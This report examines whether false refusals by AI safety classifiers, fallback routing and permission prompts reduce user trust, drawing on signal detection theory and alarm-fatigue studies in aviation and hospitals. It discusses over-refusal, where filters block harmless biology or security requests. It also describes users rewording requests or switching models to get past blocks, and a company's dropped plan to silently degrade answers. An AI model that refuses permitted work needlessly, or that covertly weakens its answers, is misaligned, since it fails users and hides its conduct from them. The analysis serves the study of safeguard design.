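# False alarms in AI safeguards and their effect on user trust and public support

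## What a false alarm is and how a refusal resembles one

Companies that run large AI models add safeguards meant to stop people from using them to do serious harm, such as building a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. The safeguards also stop harmless requests. In June 2026 the journalist Timothy B. Lee asked Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released that week, "What is protein?" This set off a safety filter, and Anthropic's system passed the question to a less capable model. Within days the same question got a normal answer, as Lee recounted in Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

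A false alarm is a warning or block triggered when no danger is present. People who study cockpits, hospital wards and control rooms have long worried that operators who hear too many false alarms stop responding to real ones. Similarly, an AI safeguard that often blocks harmless requests might become less effective, or make the public less willing to have such safeguards at all. Whether this happens depends largely on how much a refusal works like an alarm.

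### Hits, misses and the threshold

Signal detection theory is the standard way to describe how a person or device decides, on uncertain evidence, whether something is there. NYU's *Signal Detection Theory*, a teaching page, uses the example of a doctor looking for a tumour on a CT scan. If there is a tumour, saying yes is a hit and saying no is a miss. If there is no tumour, saying yes is a false alarm and saying no is a correct rejection. An alarm makes a correct rejection when it stays silent and there is nothing to detect.

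How often each outcome occurs depends partly on information, meaning how much the scan shows and how well the doctor reads it. It also depends on the criterion, or threshold, which is the level of suspicion at which the doctor says yes. A doctor who lowers the threshold finds more tumours but frightens more healthy people, and raising it does the reverse. Only a clearer scan or a doctor who reads scans more accurately can reduce both missed tumours and false alarms at once.

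Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, call a threshold "liberal" if it produces many false alarms and "conservative" if it produces many misses. AI companies use "conservative" in the opposite sense, which can cause confusion. In OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), for example, the model refuses more under a "more conservative" refusal boundary, which applies to users whom the company flags as potentially high risk.

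The right threshold depends on how common the danger is and how much harm each kind of error does. In practice, thresholds tend to be low. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators’ Adaptation to Imperfect Automation*, describe this as a fail-safe approach in engineering, and note that in safety-related fields a missed event usually does more damage than a false alarm. Jones, in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, finds the same tradeoff in collision warnings for cars, where an earlier warning gives the driver more time to brake but is more likely to be unnecessary.

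### Why most alarms about rare dangers are false

Suppose a hypothetical AI system receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, a base rate of one in 10,000. A safety filter catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It raises 99 true alarms and, because there are 999,900 harmless requests, 9,999 false ones. About 1% of its 10,098 alarms are true.

That 1% is the predictive value of the alarm. If h is the share of harmful requests that the filter catches, f the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags, and b the base rate, Bayes' theorem gives:

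predictive value = (h × b) / (h × b + f × (1 − b))

The share of alarms that are true depends mostly on the base rate. If one request in ten were harmful, the same filter would raise 99,000 true alarms and 9,000 false ones, so about 92% of its alarms would be true. At the original base rate, a filter that caught 99 of the 100 harmful requests could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in 10,000 for half of its alarms to be true.

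*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) points out that even a sensitive car warning system with a low false-alarm rate gives mostly false warnings, because collisions are rare. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) adds that false alarms become even more common when hazards are rare and designers also insist on few misses.

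The table below shows the downside of that insistence for the filter in the example. It is based on the common textbook assumption that the suspicion scores of harmful and harmless requests form two bell curves of equal width, and only the threshold changes.

| Harmful requests caught, out of 100 | Harmless requests blocked, out of 999,900 | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | about 370 | about 19% |
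| 99 | 9,999 | about 1% |
| 99.9 (on average) | about 59,000 | about 0.2% |

Catching 99 harmful requests instead of 90 means blocking roughly a thousand extra harmless requests for each extra harmful one. Beyond 99, each extra catch means blocking more than 50,000 extra harmless requests. Someone who thinks that a single harmful request could lead to a catastrophe may still accept that trade-off. Almost all the requests the filter lets through are harmless. At the middle setting, it lets through 989,902 requests, one of which is harmful.

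### Compliance and reliance

People can respond in different ways to an alarm's sound and to its silence. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), Meyer gave the two responses the names researchers still use. Compliance means acting as an alarm directs when it sounds, and reliance means assuming that all is well when it is silent. Meyer's example is a cockpit warning for ice in the carburettor, which can make an engine fail. A pilot shows compliance by dealing with the ice when the warning comes on, and reliance by giving the carburettor no thought while the warning is off.

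In theory, an operator's compliance with alarms and reliance on silence should be independent. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler explain why in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012). A sensible operator's compliance should depend on the share of alarms that are true, while reliance should depend on the share of silences that are correct. False alarms should then reduce only compliance, and misses only reliance.

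The evidence supports the second half of that claim better than the first. Dixon and colleagues had 32 students keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while watching a gauge for failures, which occurred on half the trials. One group had an automated aid that announced every failure but also sounded on 32 of the 40 trials without one. These students took 1.69 seconds on average to respond to a true alarm, against 0.41 seconds for students with a perfect aid. They also did worse at the joystick task while the alarm was silent, presumably because they kept checking the gauge even though silence meant there was no failure. Another group had an aid that never gave a false alarm but missed 32 of 40 failures. These students responded to the alarms they heard as fast as those with the perfect aid.

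Wiczorek and colleagues found the same lopsided pattern with 60 students who searched blurred grids of digits for the number 3. Before each search, a red cue meant the 3 was probably there and a green cue meant it probably was not. In both groups compared here, green cues were right 90% of the time. The group whose red cues were right 95% of the time relied on the green cues, but the group whose red cues were right only 75% of the time did not rely on them at all.

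So false alarms can make people trust a warning system less even when it is silent. Both experiments were small, though, and the danger was present in half of the trials in each. Even the least reliable alarm in either experiment was right more than half the times it sounded (40 true alarms to 32 false in the gauge task), compared with 1% in the worked example. We can't tell from these results how people would treat a cue that is wrong 99 times in 100.

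Both ideas apply loosely to AI. A user complies with a refusal by taking it as a sign that the request was risky and dropping the request. A user relies on the safeguard by assuming that any answer or action it did not block is safe.

### Mistakes, nuisances and rules

*Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), the Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on cockpit alerts, distinguishes two kinds of unwanted alert. A false alert results from a failure of the alerting system, such as a faulty sensor. A nuisance alert comes from a system that is working as designed, but is inappropriate or unnecessary in the circumstances. In a car, a collision warning on an empty road would be a false alert, while a warning about a vehicle that was in the way but has just turned off would be a nuisance alert.

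AI safeguards produce both, and they add a case with no good counterpart in the cockpit: a refusal that follows its rule correctly and still blocks a harmless person. The clearest examples come from biology, because so much of it is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge can serve good and bad ends. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) mentions live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and captopril, a blood-pressure drug that came out of research on the toxic components of snake venom. Even after Anthropic loosened the safeguards in August 2026, Fable 5 passed requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. If a vaccine researcher is blocked this way, the filter has classified the request correctly and applied the rule, so the block is not a malfunction.

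Whether blocking the vaccine researcher counts as an error depends on the definition. Anthropic describes a false positive as a filter firing on content outside the scope the company set for it, which excludes this case. In this report, a false alarm is any block with no danger present, so the researcher's case is one. A company using the first definition could therefore report a very low error rate in good faith while its filters blocked many harmless scientists.

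"What is protein?" falls in between. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users, because the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. The company deliberately blocks some requests that are very likely harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls these requests a safety margin, but still counts blocking them as false positives. Lee's question may have tripped a filter that was working as Anthropic intended at the time.

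These distinctions matter mostly because the remedies differ. Better detection reduces mistakes, and a system that takes more account of the situation gives fewer nuisance alarms. Neither helps the vaccine researcher, who needs a different rule or a way to prove their identity. Anthropic and OpenAI now run programmes that vet biologists and security professionals and give them looser limits.

### The safeguards in question

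Some refusals come from the model itself, because its developers have trained it to decline certain requests. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* gives the example of a request to steal credentials. Such training can also cause false refusals, also called over-refusals. *Say No Too Often* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 40 papers on the subject, defines these as rejections of benign requests because of overly cautious training.

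A safety classifier is a separate, usually smaller AI system that checks the main model's inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as risky. One such classifier blocked the question "What is protein?" To retrain its biology classifier, Anthropic rewrote its written rules on what to allow and block, created new training data from them, and checked that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use research requests. The company says the classifier got better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, and that its boundary now lets more requests through. In signal detection, the first change is called an increase in sensitivity and the second a shift in threshold.

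Classifiers can stop people for reasons that have little to do with the question they just asked. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. According to an OpenAI help page, an account that has recently sent many requests that look risky to OpenAI's systems may temporarily face additional checks, which may slow every request to certain models, whatever it is about. OpenAI also tells software developers that it may occasionally flag legitimate security research while it is still calibrating these systems.

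When a classifier flags a request, the system can send it to a less capable model instead of refusing. This is called fallback. Flagged biology requests to Fable 5 go to Claude Opus 5, and flagged offensive hacking requests go to the older Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice, and a label shows which model answered. The conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back, which can trigger the block again if the original request is still in the conversation. The system blocks some requests without sending them to another model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning among these.

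When Anthropic released Fable 5, it said it would lower the quality of answers to people who seemed to be developing rival AI models, without telling them when it did so. According to Understanding AI, the company dropped this plan a day later, after an outcry, and switched to a visible fallback. A silent safeguard gives users no alarm to comply with. Its whole effect is on reliance, because a user who gets a poor answer cannot tell whether the safeguard weakened it or the model was just wrong.

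Permission prompts are a feature of AI agents, which carry out actions as well as answer questions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, traditionally asked for the user's approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that this keeps users safe but makes them click "approve" a lot.

### Where the comparison fails

An alarm leaves the decision to somebody else. Onnasch and colleagues describe this with a model that divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. An alarm system automates the first two at most. When an AI system refuses a request, it automates all four by detecting a risk, deciding to block the request, and blocking it.

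Designers who follow American rules for airliner cockpits assume that the crew is in charge and can dismiss an alarm, but they worry about it happening too easily. FAA (2022) requires that pilots be able to acknowledge most warnings and then suppress the sound or light that drew their attention. Under the agency's guidance, the control that silences an alert when the alerting system itself has failed must not be so easy to reach that a pilot could press it out of habit.

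Someone who meets a refusal has no such control. They can rephrase the request, take it to another tool, or give up. On its help page, OpenAI suggests narrowing the request and leaving out unnecessary detail, and in some cases it offers a retry on a faster but weaker model. It also warns that new wording does not change whether a request is allowed. People can report a mistake, but the report does not immediately lift the checks on their account. Anthropic lets users turn off automatic fallback, so that the conversation pauses at a block instead of switching models. For some categories of request, including biology, it charges for the blocked attempt even if the model has not produced any output. It says this is to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards.

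The usual worry about false alarms, that they teach people to ignore warnings, therefore does not apply directly to refusals. A pilot who has stopped believing a warning can ignore it, but a refusal still blocks a user who has stopped believing refusals. If false refusals do weaken AI safeguards, they must do so indirectly, by leading users to switch to a less guarded model, learn which wordings get through, or turn against the rules behind the refusals.

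The two situations also differ in who gains from a true alarm. The pilot is on the aeroplane, so a correct warning may save the pilot's own life, which is a reason to put up with the wrong ones. AI refusals of the kind described here mainly protect other people from the user. A harmless user gets nothing from correct refusals and never sees one, since they go to people with harmful requests. In the worked example 1% of all alarms were true, but for anyone who sends only harmless requests the figure is zero. At 20 requests a day and a false-alarm rate of 1%, such a person would be wrongly blocked about once every five days. In practice, a biologist or a security engineer meets far more false alarms than someone planning a holiday. Yang and colleagues similarly complain that researchers score models on how often they refuse and overlook how people perceive the refusals, although the same rate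 can make for very different experiences.

Someone who is refused an answer about what protein is knows immediately that the alarm is false, or at least that they meant no harm, whereas a pilot often has to check the instruments to tell whether a warning is false. The students in the gauge experiment went along with 93% of the true alarms and 35% of the false ones, so they were evidently checking but sometimes got it wrong. Users doing dual-use work can be less sure that a refusal is a false alarm, because a well-meaning researcher may not be the best judge of what a stranger could do with the same answer.

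Permission prompts are much closer to true alarms. The agent stops so the user can review a proposed command and decide whether to allow it. If the user approves without reading or turns the prompts off, a dangerous command can go through, just as a real danger can go unaddressed when pilots ignore warnings. Unlike a cockpit alarm, which sounds when a sensor detects something abnormal, a permission prompt can appear for a whole class of actions, even harmless ones, as if its threshold were set close to zero. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

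That announcement also made a classifier the default in place of the prompts for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans, starting 14 August 2026. The classifier lets safe commands run and blocks risky ones. When it blocks a command, the agent looks for another way or asks the user. The prompts return if the agent cannot make progress after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Because the classifier makes the decision that the user used to make, this safeguard now works more like a refusal, except that it refuses the agent.

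## The view that false alarms teach people to ignore or disable safeguards

The best-known view of false alarms is that they waste time and also teach people to ignore or disable the alarm. After a week of burnt toast, the owner of a smoke detector may stop getting up to look, or take out the battery, even though the detector still detects smoke as well as it did before. Schuler and Yang, in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, trace the name for this, the cry-wolf effect, to the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, who wrote about it in the 1980s. In 1988 another psychologist, Robert Sorkin, published an article in an acoustics journal titled "Why are people turning off our alarms?"

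A person with a poor alarm can do worse than a person without one. Wickens and Colcombe cite work by Sorkin and David Woods which found that people with an alarm can outperform unaided people only when the alarm's false-alarm rate is fairly low. A designer who lowers the alarm's threshold to be safe could therefore end up with a system that catches fewer real dangers.

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley used the word "disuse" for the neglect or underuse of automation, in contrast to "misuse", which is relying on it too much. They wrote that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, often because designers balance false alarms against misses without considering how rare the danger is. On this account, an operator who tapes over a buzzer is reacting to a design fault.

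### Alarms that people cannot check

Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, had 138 students work on computer tasks while alarms interrupted them. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students answered alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true, a pattern psychologists call probability matching. The other 10% or so answered either all the alarms or none. The urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task made only a modest difference.

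Probability matching may feel like a sensible compromise, but it is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If a share p of the alarms are true and the person answers a share r of them at random, then:

share of correct decisions = p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − r)

When 30% of alarms are true, people who answer a random 30% of them make the correct decision 58% of the time, while people who ignore them all are correct 70% of the time. Ignoring every alarm produces the most correct decisions whenever fewer than half are true, and answering every alarm does so whenever more than half are true.

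In that calculation, a missed danger is no worse than a wasted response, which is rarely true outside a laboratory. If a miss does harm L and a needless response does harm C, it is worth answering every alarm as long as p is greater than C / (C + L). An alarm that is right 1% of the time, like the hypothetical filter described earlier, is worth answering if a miss is more than 99 times as bad as a needless response, as it probably would be for a fire on an aeroplane.

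False alarms also make people respond more slowly. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) describes a 1995 study by Getty and colleagues in which people mostly responded quickly as long as at least 39% of the alarms were true. When only 25% were true, responses were clearly slower.

Manzey and colleagues then ran four experiments of their own, with 256 people in all. Participants played the operator of a chemical plant, doing mental arithmetic to order supplies while about six containers of finished product a minute passed a control station. An alarm system showed a red light for a faulty container and a green light for a good one, and participants had five seconds to send the container for rework or let it pass. The system caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones.

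The researchers kept the alarm the same and changed only how many containers were faulty, so 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of red lights were true, depending on the group. Participants practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer after each wrong decision, and then saw the actual figures. A correct decision earned two points, and either kind of error lost two.

In the first experiment, 56 people had no way to check a red light before acting. By the second half, people whose alarms were true 10% of the time answered about 16% of them, while those whose alarms were true 70% or 90% of the time answered nearly all. Of the 35 people whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored at least 90% of them, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered almost every one. Despite these differences, the average response rates at the lower end looked like probability matching. People with less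 reliable alarms got more arithmetic done because they spent less time on the alarms.

All five groups had the same device, with the same detection rate and false-alarm rate. The differences in their behaviour came from how rare the faults were. This supports Parasuraman and Riley's complaint about designers who overlook the base rate.

In *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, Wiczorek and Manzey tested whether people ignored the alarms because they had lost trust in them, apparently with the same 56 people. Participants who thought the alarms were more reliable answered them more often (the correlation was 0.65), but the trust they reported did not explain the link. Reported trust was lowest in the group whose alarms were right half the time, and higher in the group whose alarms were right only 10% of the time. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that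 the ratings mainly reflected how predictable the alarm was.

The result is tentative because it relies on a single scale to measure trust. If it holds, many people who ignore alarms have considered how likely an alarm is to be real and decided to spend their time on something else. A campaign to restore their trust would then do little unless the alarms also became more accurate.

People can also learn to follow an alarm. Schuler and Yang had 41 students keep a drifting circle centred with a joystick while an automated aid helped them look for people in photographs from a simulated drone. The aid's danger alerts were right 70% of the time, but nobody told the students this. Over 100 trials, the share of alerts that they followed without checking the photographs rose from 29% to 54%. By the end, about 15 students followed nearly every alert without checking, and about as many almost never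 did. The second group was not necessarily ignoring the alerts, since those students may have looked at the photographs before following them.

### Alarms that people can check

Operators can often look at an instrument or out of the window before they act. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 80 people could open an image that showed for certain whether a container was faulty. Checking the image took about eight seconds, during which they could not do the arithmetic.

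With this option, the cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when only 10% of alarms were true, people kept checking almost all of them and made the correct decision on 98%. The researchers had expected people to ignore these alarms, since doing so would nearly always have been right. Across the two groups with the least reliable alarms, only two people ignored more than half of the alarms in the second block. But checking reduced the amount of other work people did. Where half of the alarms or fewer were true, they completed about 61 supply orders on average, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

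Participants were also much more willing to risk reworking a good container than to risk letting a faulty one through, although both errors carried the same two-point penalty. When 90% of alarms were true, they most often acted without checking and accepted a 10% risk of the first error, but when 10% were true, hardly anyone accepted a 10% risk of the second. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the chemical-plant scenario may have made misses seem worse, or that people would rather make a mistake by following a machine than by overruling it.

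A third experiment, with 60 people, nearly doubled the time a check took, to about 14 seconds. This made little difference, and only three people ignored more than 80% of their alarms. In the fourth experiment, another 60 people had to operate a set of coolant valves in the right order at the same time. The cry-wolf effect returned in the group whose alarms were true 10% of the time. This group ignored most of its alarms, and three of its 12 members ignored more than 90%. When 30% of alarms were true, checking was still the most common response.

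The evidence supports this view for people who cannot check an alarm, or who are very busy and have learned that almost all of the alarms are false, but the laboratory evidence goes against it for people who have time to check. The participants were all students who had spent an hour or two with an alarm in a setting where nobody could be hurt, so it is hard to know how far either result would apply to someone who has worked with the same alarm for ten years.

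### Whether doubt spreads to the whole system

False alarms may reduce reliance as well as compliance. In the gauge experiment by Dixon and colleagues, they reduced both, while misses reduced only reliance.

The students with the false-alarm-prone aid were less accurate at spotting failures than students with no aid, and took longer to respond, averaging 1.91 seconds compared with 0.82 seconds. Students whose aid missed four out of five failures were not significantly less accurate than students with no aid.

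Dixon and colleagues offer three possible explanations. The extra sounds may have distracted the students. Students may have kept glancing at the gauge to be ready to judge the next alarm. Or false alarms may be so noticeable that people conclude the whole system is error-prone and stop distinguishing between kinds of error. Anyone who responds to a false alarm soon learns that it was false, whereas a miss can easily go unnoticed.

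The last explanation would matter most for designers. Lowering the alarm's threshold is supposed to let people relax when it is silent, because it will rarely miss anything. If people judge the whole system by its false alarms, they will not relax, and the added false alarms will annoy them without that benefit.

Manzey and colleagues found no such spread. In their first experiment, everyone in the three groups with the most reliable green lights relied on those lights, whether half or 90% of the red lights were false. Reliance fell sharply only for some people in the group whose green lights were right 41% of the time. But the groups with the most false alarms also had the most trustworthy green lights, which could have hidden any harm from the false alarms. The researchers say they did not design the experiments to look for such an effect.

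Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots do a steering task while a display warned them of other aircraft. With a lower alert threshold, which produced four false alerts for every miss, the pilots complied less with the alerts but steered better. Wickens and Colcombe accept that the lower compliance is a cry-wolf effect, but conclude that a higher false-alarm rate can be justified because misses appear to be harmful. The loss of compliance is therefore much better established than the loss of trust in the whole system.

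### Alarms that organisations switched off

Participants in these experiments could ignore an alarm but could not turn it off, whereas people at work sometimes can. Diack, Blundell and Li report in *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* that seven of 26 controllers in West Africa said they inhibited a collision alert that had been false 313 times out of 315. Managers and regulators can also disable an alarm for everyone, as official investigations of two well-known accidents found.

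In August 1997 a Korean Air Boeing 747 flew into a hill on its approach to Guam at night, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The airport had a system to alert controllers when an aircraft flew dangerously low, but the Federal Aviation Administration had disabled it within 54 nautical miles of the airport because it produced so many nuisance warnings. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in its 2000 report that a working system would have alerted the controller about a minute before the crash, in time to warn the crew.

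The board named the inhibition as a contributing factor, along with the captain's fatigue and the airline's training. It put the main blame on the captain for not properly briefing or flying the approach, and on the other two crew members for failing to monitor and challenge him. The nuisance warnings were the reason a final safeguard was missing, but they did not cause the aircraft to fly too low.

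On the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, where 11 workers died in April 2010, someone had set the general alarm so that the fire and gas sensors could not trigger it automatically. The sensors still sent readings to the bridge, but a crew member had to decide whether to sound the alarm. The rig's chief electronics technician told investigators that managers did not want false alarms to wake people at three in the morning. Transocean, the rig's owner, replied that the setting was deliberate and followed normal maritime practice. In its 2011 report, the US Coast Guard listed bypassed gas alarms and automatic shutdown systems among the failings that made the disaster harder to prevent or contain. Investigators traced the blowout itself to other causes, including a failed cement seal in the well and a pressure test that workers had misread.

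The explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in July 1994 often appears alongside these two, but it fits the view less well. After a lightning storm upset the plant, liquid built up in a vessel because its outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed it as open. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, blamed an excess of badly prioritised alarms, control-room displays that gave no overview, poor maintenance, and a modification the company had not properly assessed. Nobody had switched the alarms off, and the plant really was in trouble. The operators missed what mattered because too many alarms came at once, which would have been a problem even if every alarm had been true.

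The Guam and Deepwater Horizon accidents show that false alarms can lead sensible people to disable a safeguard, which can remove a chance to save lives. They can't show how often this happens, because investigators study accidents, and turning off an alarm rarely leads to an official report if no harm follows.

### What the view predicts for AI refusals

A refusal stops the request even if the user doubts it, so the view applies to what the user does next. If the view is right, people who have met many false refusals would be less likely to drop a request after another one, and more likely to reword it, try again or take it to another model. People who have seen many unnecessary permission prompts would approve new ones without reading them. The equivalent of the Guam case would be a company or university moving all its staff to a less guarded model because refusals kept interrupting their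 work.

The predicted effect should be strongest among biologists and security engineers, who are also the harmless users most likely to ask for something that would be dangerous in the wrong hands. A virologist who has learned to ignore refusals may also bypass a justified one.

The experiments on checking are less reassuring for AI safeguards than for ordinary alarms. People kept checking alarms that were true 10% of the time because some of them revealed a real fault. For a user who sends only harmless requests, every refusal is a false alarm, and none of the experiments tested an alarm that was never true. If the pattern in the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues continues below 10%, almost everyone would disregard such an alarm.

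This view also implies that a company might prevent more harm by blocking less. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) models this possibility for weather warnings. In the standard model, a forecaster should issue a warning when the probability of bad weather exceeds the cost of precautions divided by the loss they would prevent. Roulston and Smith add the assumption that people comply less as false alarms increase, and find that it can then be better to wait for a higher probability. Waiting helps most when people are moderately intolerant of false alarms and forecasters can quite often be highly confident that the event is coming. An AI company may find it hard to be that confident often enough, because catastrophic misuse is rare and most suspicious requests are ambiguous.

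A weather warning doesn't protect people who ignore it. An AI safeguard that blocks a request works even if the user distrusts it, so the argument that false alarms weaken safeguards applies to AI only if enough people find a way around the blocks or stop using the guarded model.

These predictions can be tested by comparing people who have recently had many false refusals with people who do similar work but have had few. If the predictions are right, the first group should reword, retry and switch models more often, and the gap should narrow after a company makes its refusals more accurate. If Dixon and colleagues' result also applies to AI safeguards, the first group should have less trust in answers that no safeguard affected.

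## The view that people tolerate false alarms outside the laboratory

Sceptics about the cry-wolf effect argue that false alarms do much less damage in real life than in experiments, because people in real life know more about the situation and have more at stake. In the chemical-plant experiments, students had two points at stake each time a red light came on, and some could judge it only by how often earlier lights had been wrong. A nurse who hears a heart monitor knows the child in the bed and what could happen if the alarm is real. On this view, people put up with many false alarms because they judge each alarm on its merits.

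Extra information can make a very unreliable alarm useful. Suppose that 1% of a monitor's alarms are true, which is odds of 1 to 99. Ten minutes before one alarm, a nurse noticed that the patient looked grey. Suppose this is 50 times as common before a true alarm as before a false one. Multiplying the odds by 50 gives 50 to 99, or about a one in three chance that the alarm is true. If the patient had been sitting up and playing, the odds would have fallen. A nurse with enough clues like these could ignore nearly all the false alarms and still respond to the true ones.

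A low response rate is weak evidence of a cry-wolf effect, since well-informed people should ignore most false alarms. The harm comes when people respond to true alarms late or not at all. True alarms are rare in most workplaces, so researchers struggle to observe enough of them.

### Air traffic controllers

A conflict alert warns an air traffic controller that two aircraft may pass too close to each other. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) studied flight tracks and controllers' actions around 495 of these alerts for aircraft en route between airports. They classed 45% of the alerts as false, and the rate ranged from 28% to 58%, apparently depending on the control centre.

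Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered. But Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that any unanswered alerts were true, or that these controllers responded more slowly. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. The researchers concluded that the alert's algorithms needed no substantial change.

The controllers could act early because they were watching the same traffic as the alert system. When a conflict was hard to picture, they relied on the system more and complied with its alerts less. Their tolerance of false alerts may therefore have depended on being able to see the danger for themselves.

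This study is compatible with the cry-wolf experiments, although it is often set against them. Even where 58% of alerts were false, 42% were true, and people in the experiment by Getty and colleagues mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true. The West African controllers who inhibited their collision alert were also trained professionals with lives at stake, so training and high stakes may not be enough to keep people responding when almost every alert is false.

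### Nurses and patient monitors

Hospitals are a harder test because so few of their alarms need a response. Researchers describe an alarm as "actionable" if it calls for treatment or at least a consultation. In *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions*, Paine, Goel and colleagues (2016) found that the actionable share ranged from under 1% to 36% across hospital settings. Alarm fatigue was already a widespread concern. In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, named it the most common contributing factor in serious incidents involving alarms. Yet only two of the 32 studies in the review had tested whether nurses exposed to more alarms responded more slowly.

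One of the two was Bonafide and colleagues' *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (2015). The researchers filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 patients at a children's hospital for 210 hours, during which the monitors sounded 5,070 alarms. In the intensive care unit, 12.9% of the alarms for clinical conditions were actionable, and on the general ward 1.0% were. The researchers then took potentially critical alarms that went off when no clinician was in the room, and timed how long the nurse took to enter or look in. Nurses were slower when the same patient had produced more non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours:

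| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Response time in intensive care | Response time on the ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

This looks like alarm fatigue, but the sample was too small for the researchers to adjust for workload or for how ill the patients were. A nurse might have been slow just because there was a very sick patient next door. "Potentially critical" also described only the type of alarm, and nearly all of these alarms needed no action. A nurse who had checked a wriggling baby six times and found a loose sensor each time would have been sensible to take longer to respond to the seventh alarm. The table doesn't show whether nurses were also late for patients who needed them.

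A larger study by the same group, Bonafide, Localio, Holmes and colleagues' *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017), covered 100 patients and 38 nurses on one unit over 551 hours. The monitors produced 11,745 alarms, of which 50 were actionable. This time the researchers could adjust for several factors at once, and they found that the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to response time.

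Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that nurses' response times varied with the circumstances. The typical response took 10.4 minutes, but nurses reached patients with a lethal heart-rhythm alarm in 1.2 minutes. They took 3.5 minutes if they had only one patient and 10.6 minutes if they had more than two. They were about twice as fast if the patient had already had an alarm that needed intervention, and about twice as slow if family members were in the room, perhaps because nurses expected the family to call for help.

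According to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, nurses answered actionable alarms in under a minute on average. Bonafide told HealthDay that the nurses' intuition about which alarms mattered was correct, and that the slow responses had not endangered any of the 100 patients. This is the best evidence for the sceptics, though it comes from very few alarms. It may also be partly circular. The 2015 study counted an alarm as actionable mainly if someone acted on it. If the 2017 study did the same, a problem that passed before a slow nurse arrived would usually have counted as non-actionable.

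The adjustment for other factors probably explains most of the difference between the two studies. The mix of patients explains less, since the earlier study found the slowdown on the ward as well as in intensive care. But the adjustment could also have hidden some real alarm fatigue. The researchers treated time into the shift as a measure of physical and mental fatigue, though nurses also hear more false alarms as a shift goes on. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that responses in the 2017 study became 15% slower with each hour of a shift. If that compounds, a nurse would take about three times as long to respond after eight hours.

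The other study in the review by Paine and colleagues suggests that workload may slow nurses' responses. Voepel-Lewis and colleagues found that nurses on an adult ward took 57.6 seconds to respond to the quarter of patients with the most alarms, compared with 45.4 seconds for the quarter with the fewest. The number of false alarms was not linked to response time in this way. A true alarm takes a nurse at least as long to deal with as a false one, so the total number of alarms could slow nurses down even if they trusted every alarm.

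More recent fieldwork fits this. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments over two months. At the two busier hospitals, an alarm sounded about every 30 seconds. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm alarms for severe problems, such as a stopped heart, and 132 seconds for less severe ones. Confirming a severe alarm took one second longer for every 128 extra alarms an hour, while fewer than five extra alarms an hour added a second for less severe ones. At those rates, doubling the number of alarms at a busy department would add about one second to the time taken to confirm a severe alarm and about 25 seconds for a less severe one.

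The staff seem to have prioritized the most important alarms and let the others wait. However, the researchers could not tell which alarms were true, and staff could confirm an alarm on a screen without helping the patient. The equipment may also explain part of the gap between severe and minor alarms, since staff had to confirm severe ones by hand at the bedside, while minor ones stopped on their own if the patient's readings returned to normal. In interviews, some staff thought that colleagues still reacted quickly to severe alarms, but one nurse compared the department to the boy who cried wolf.

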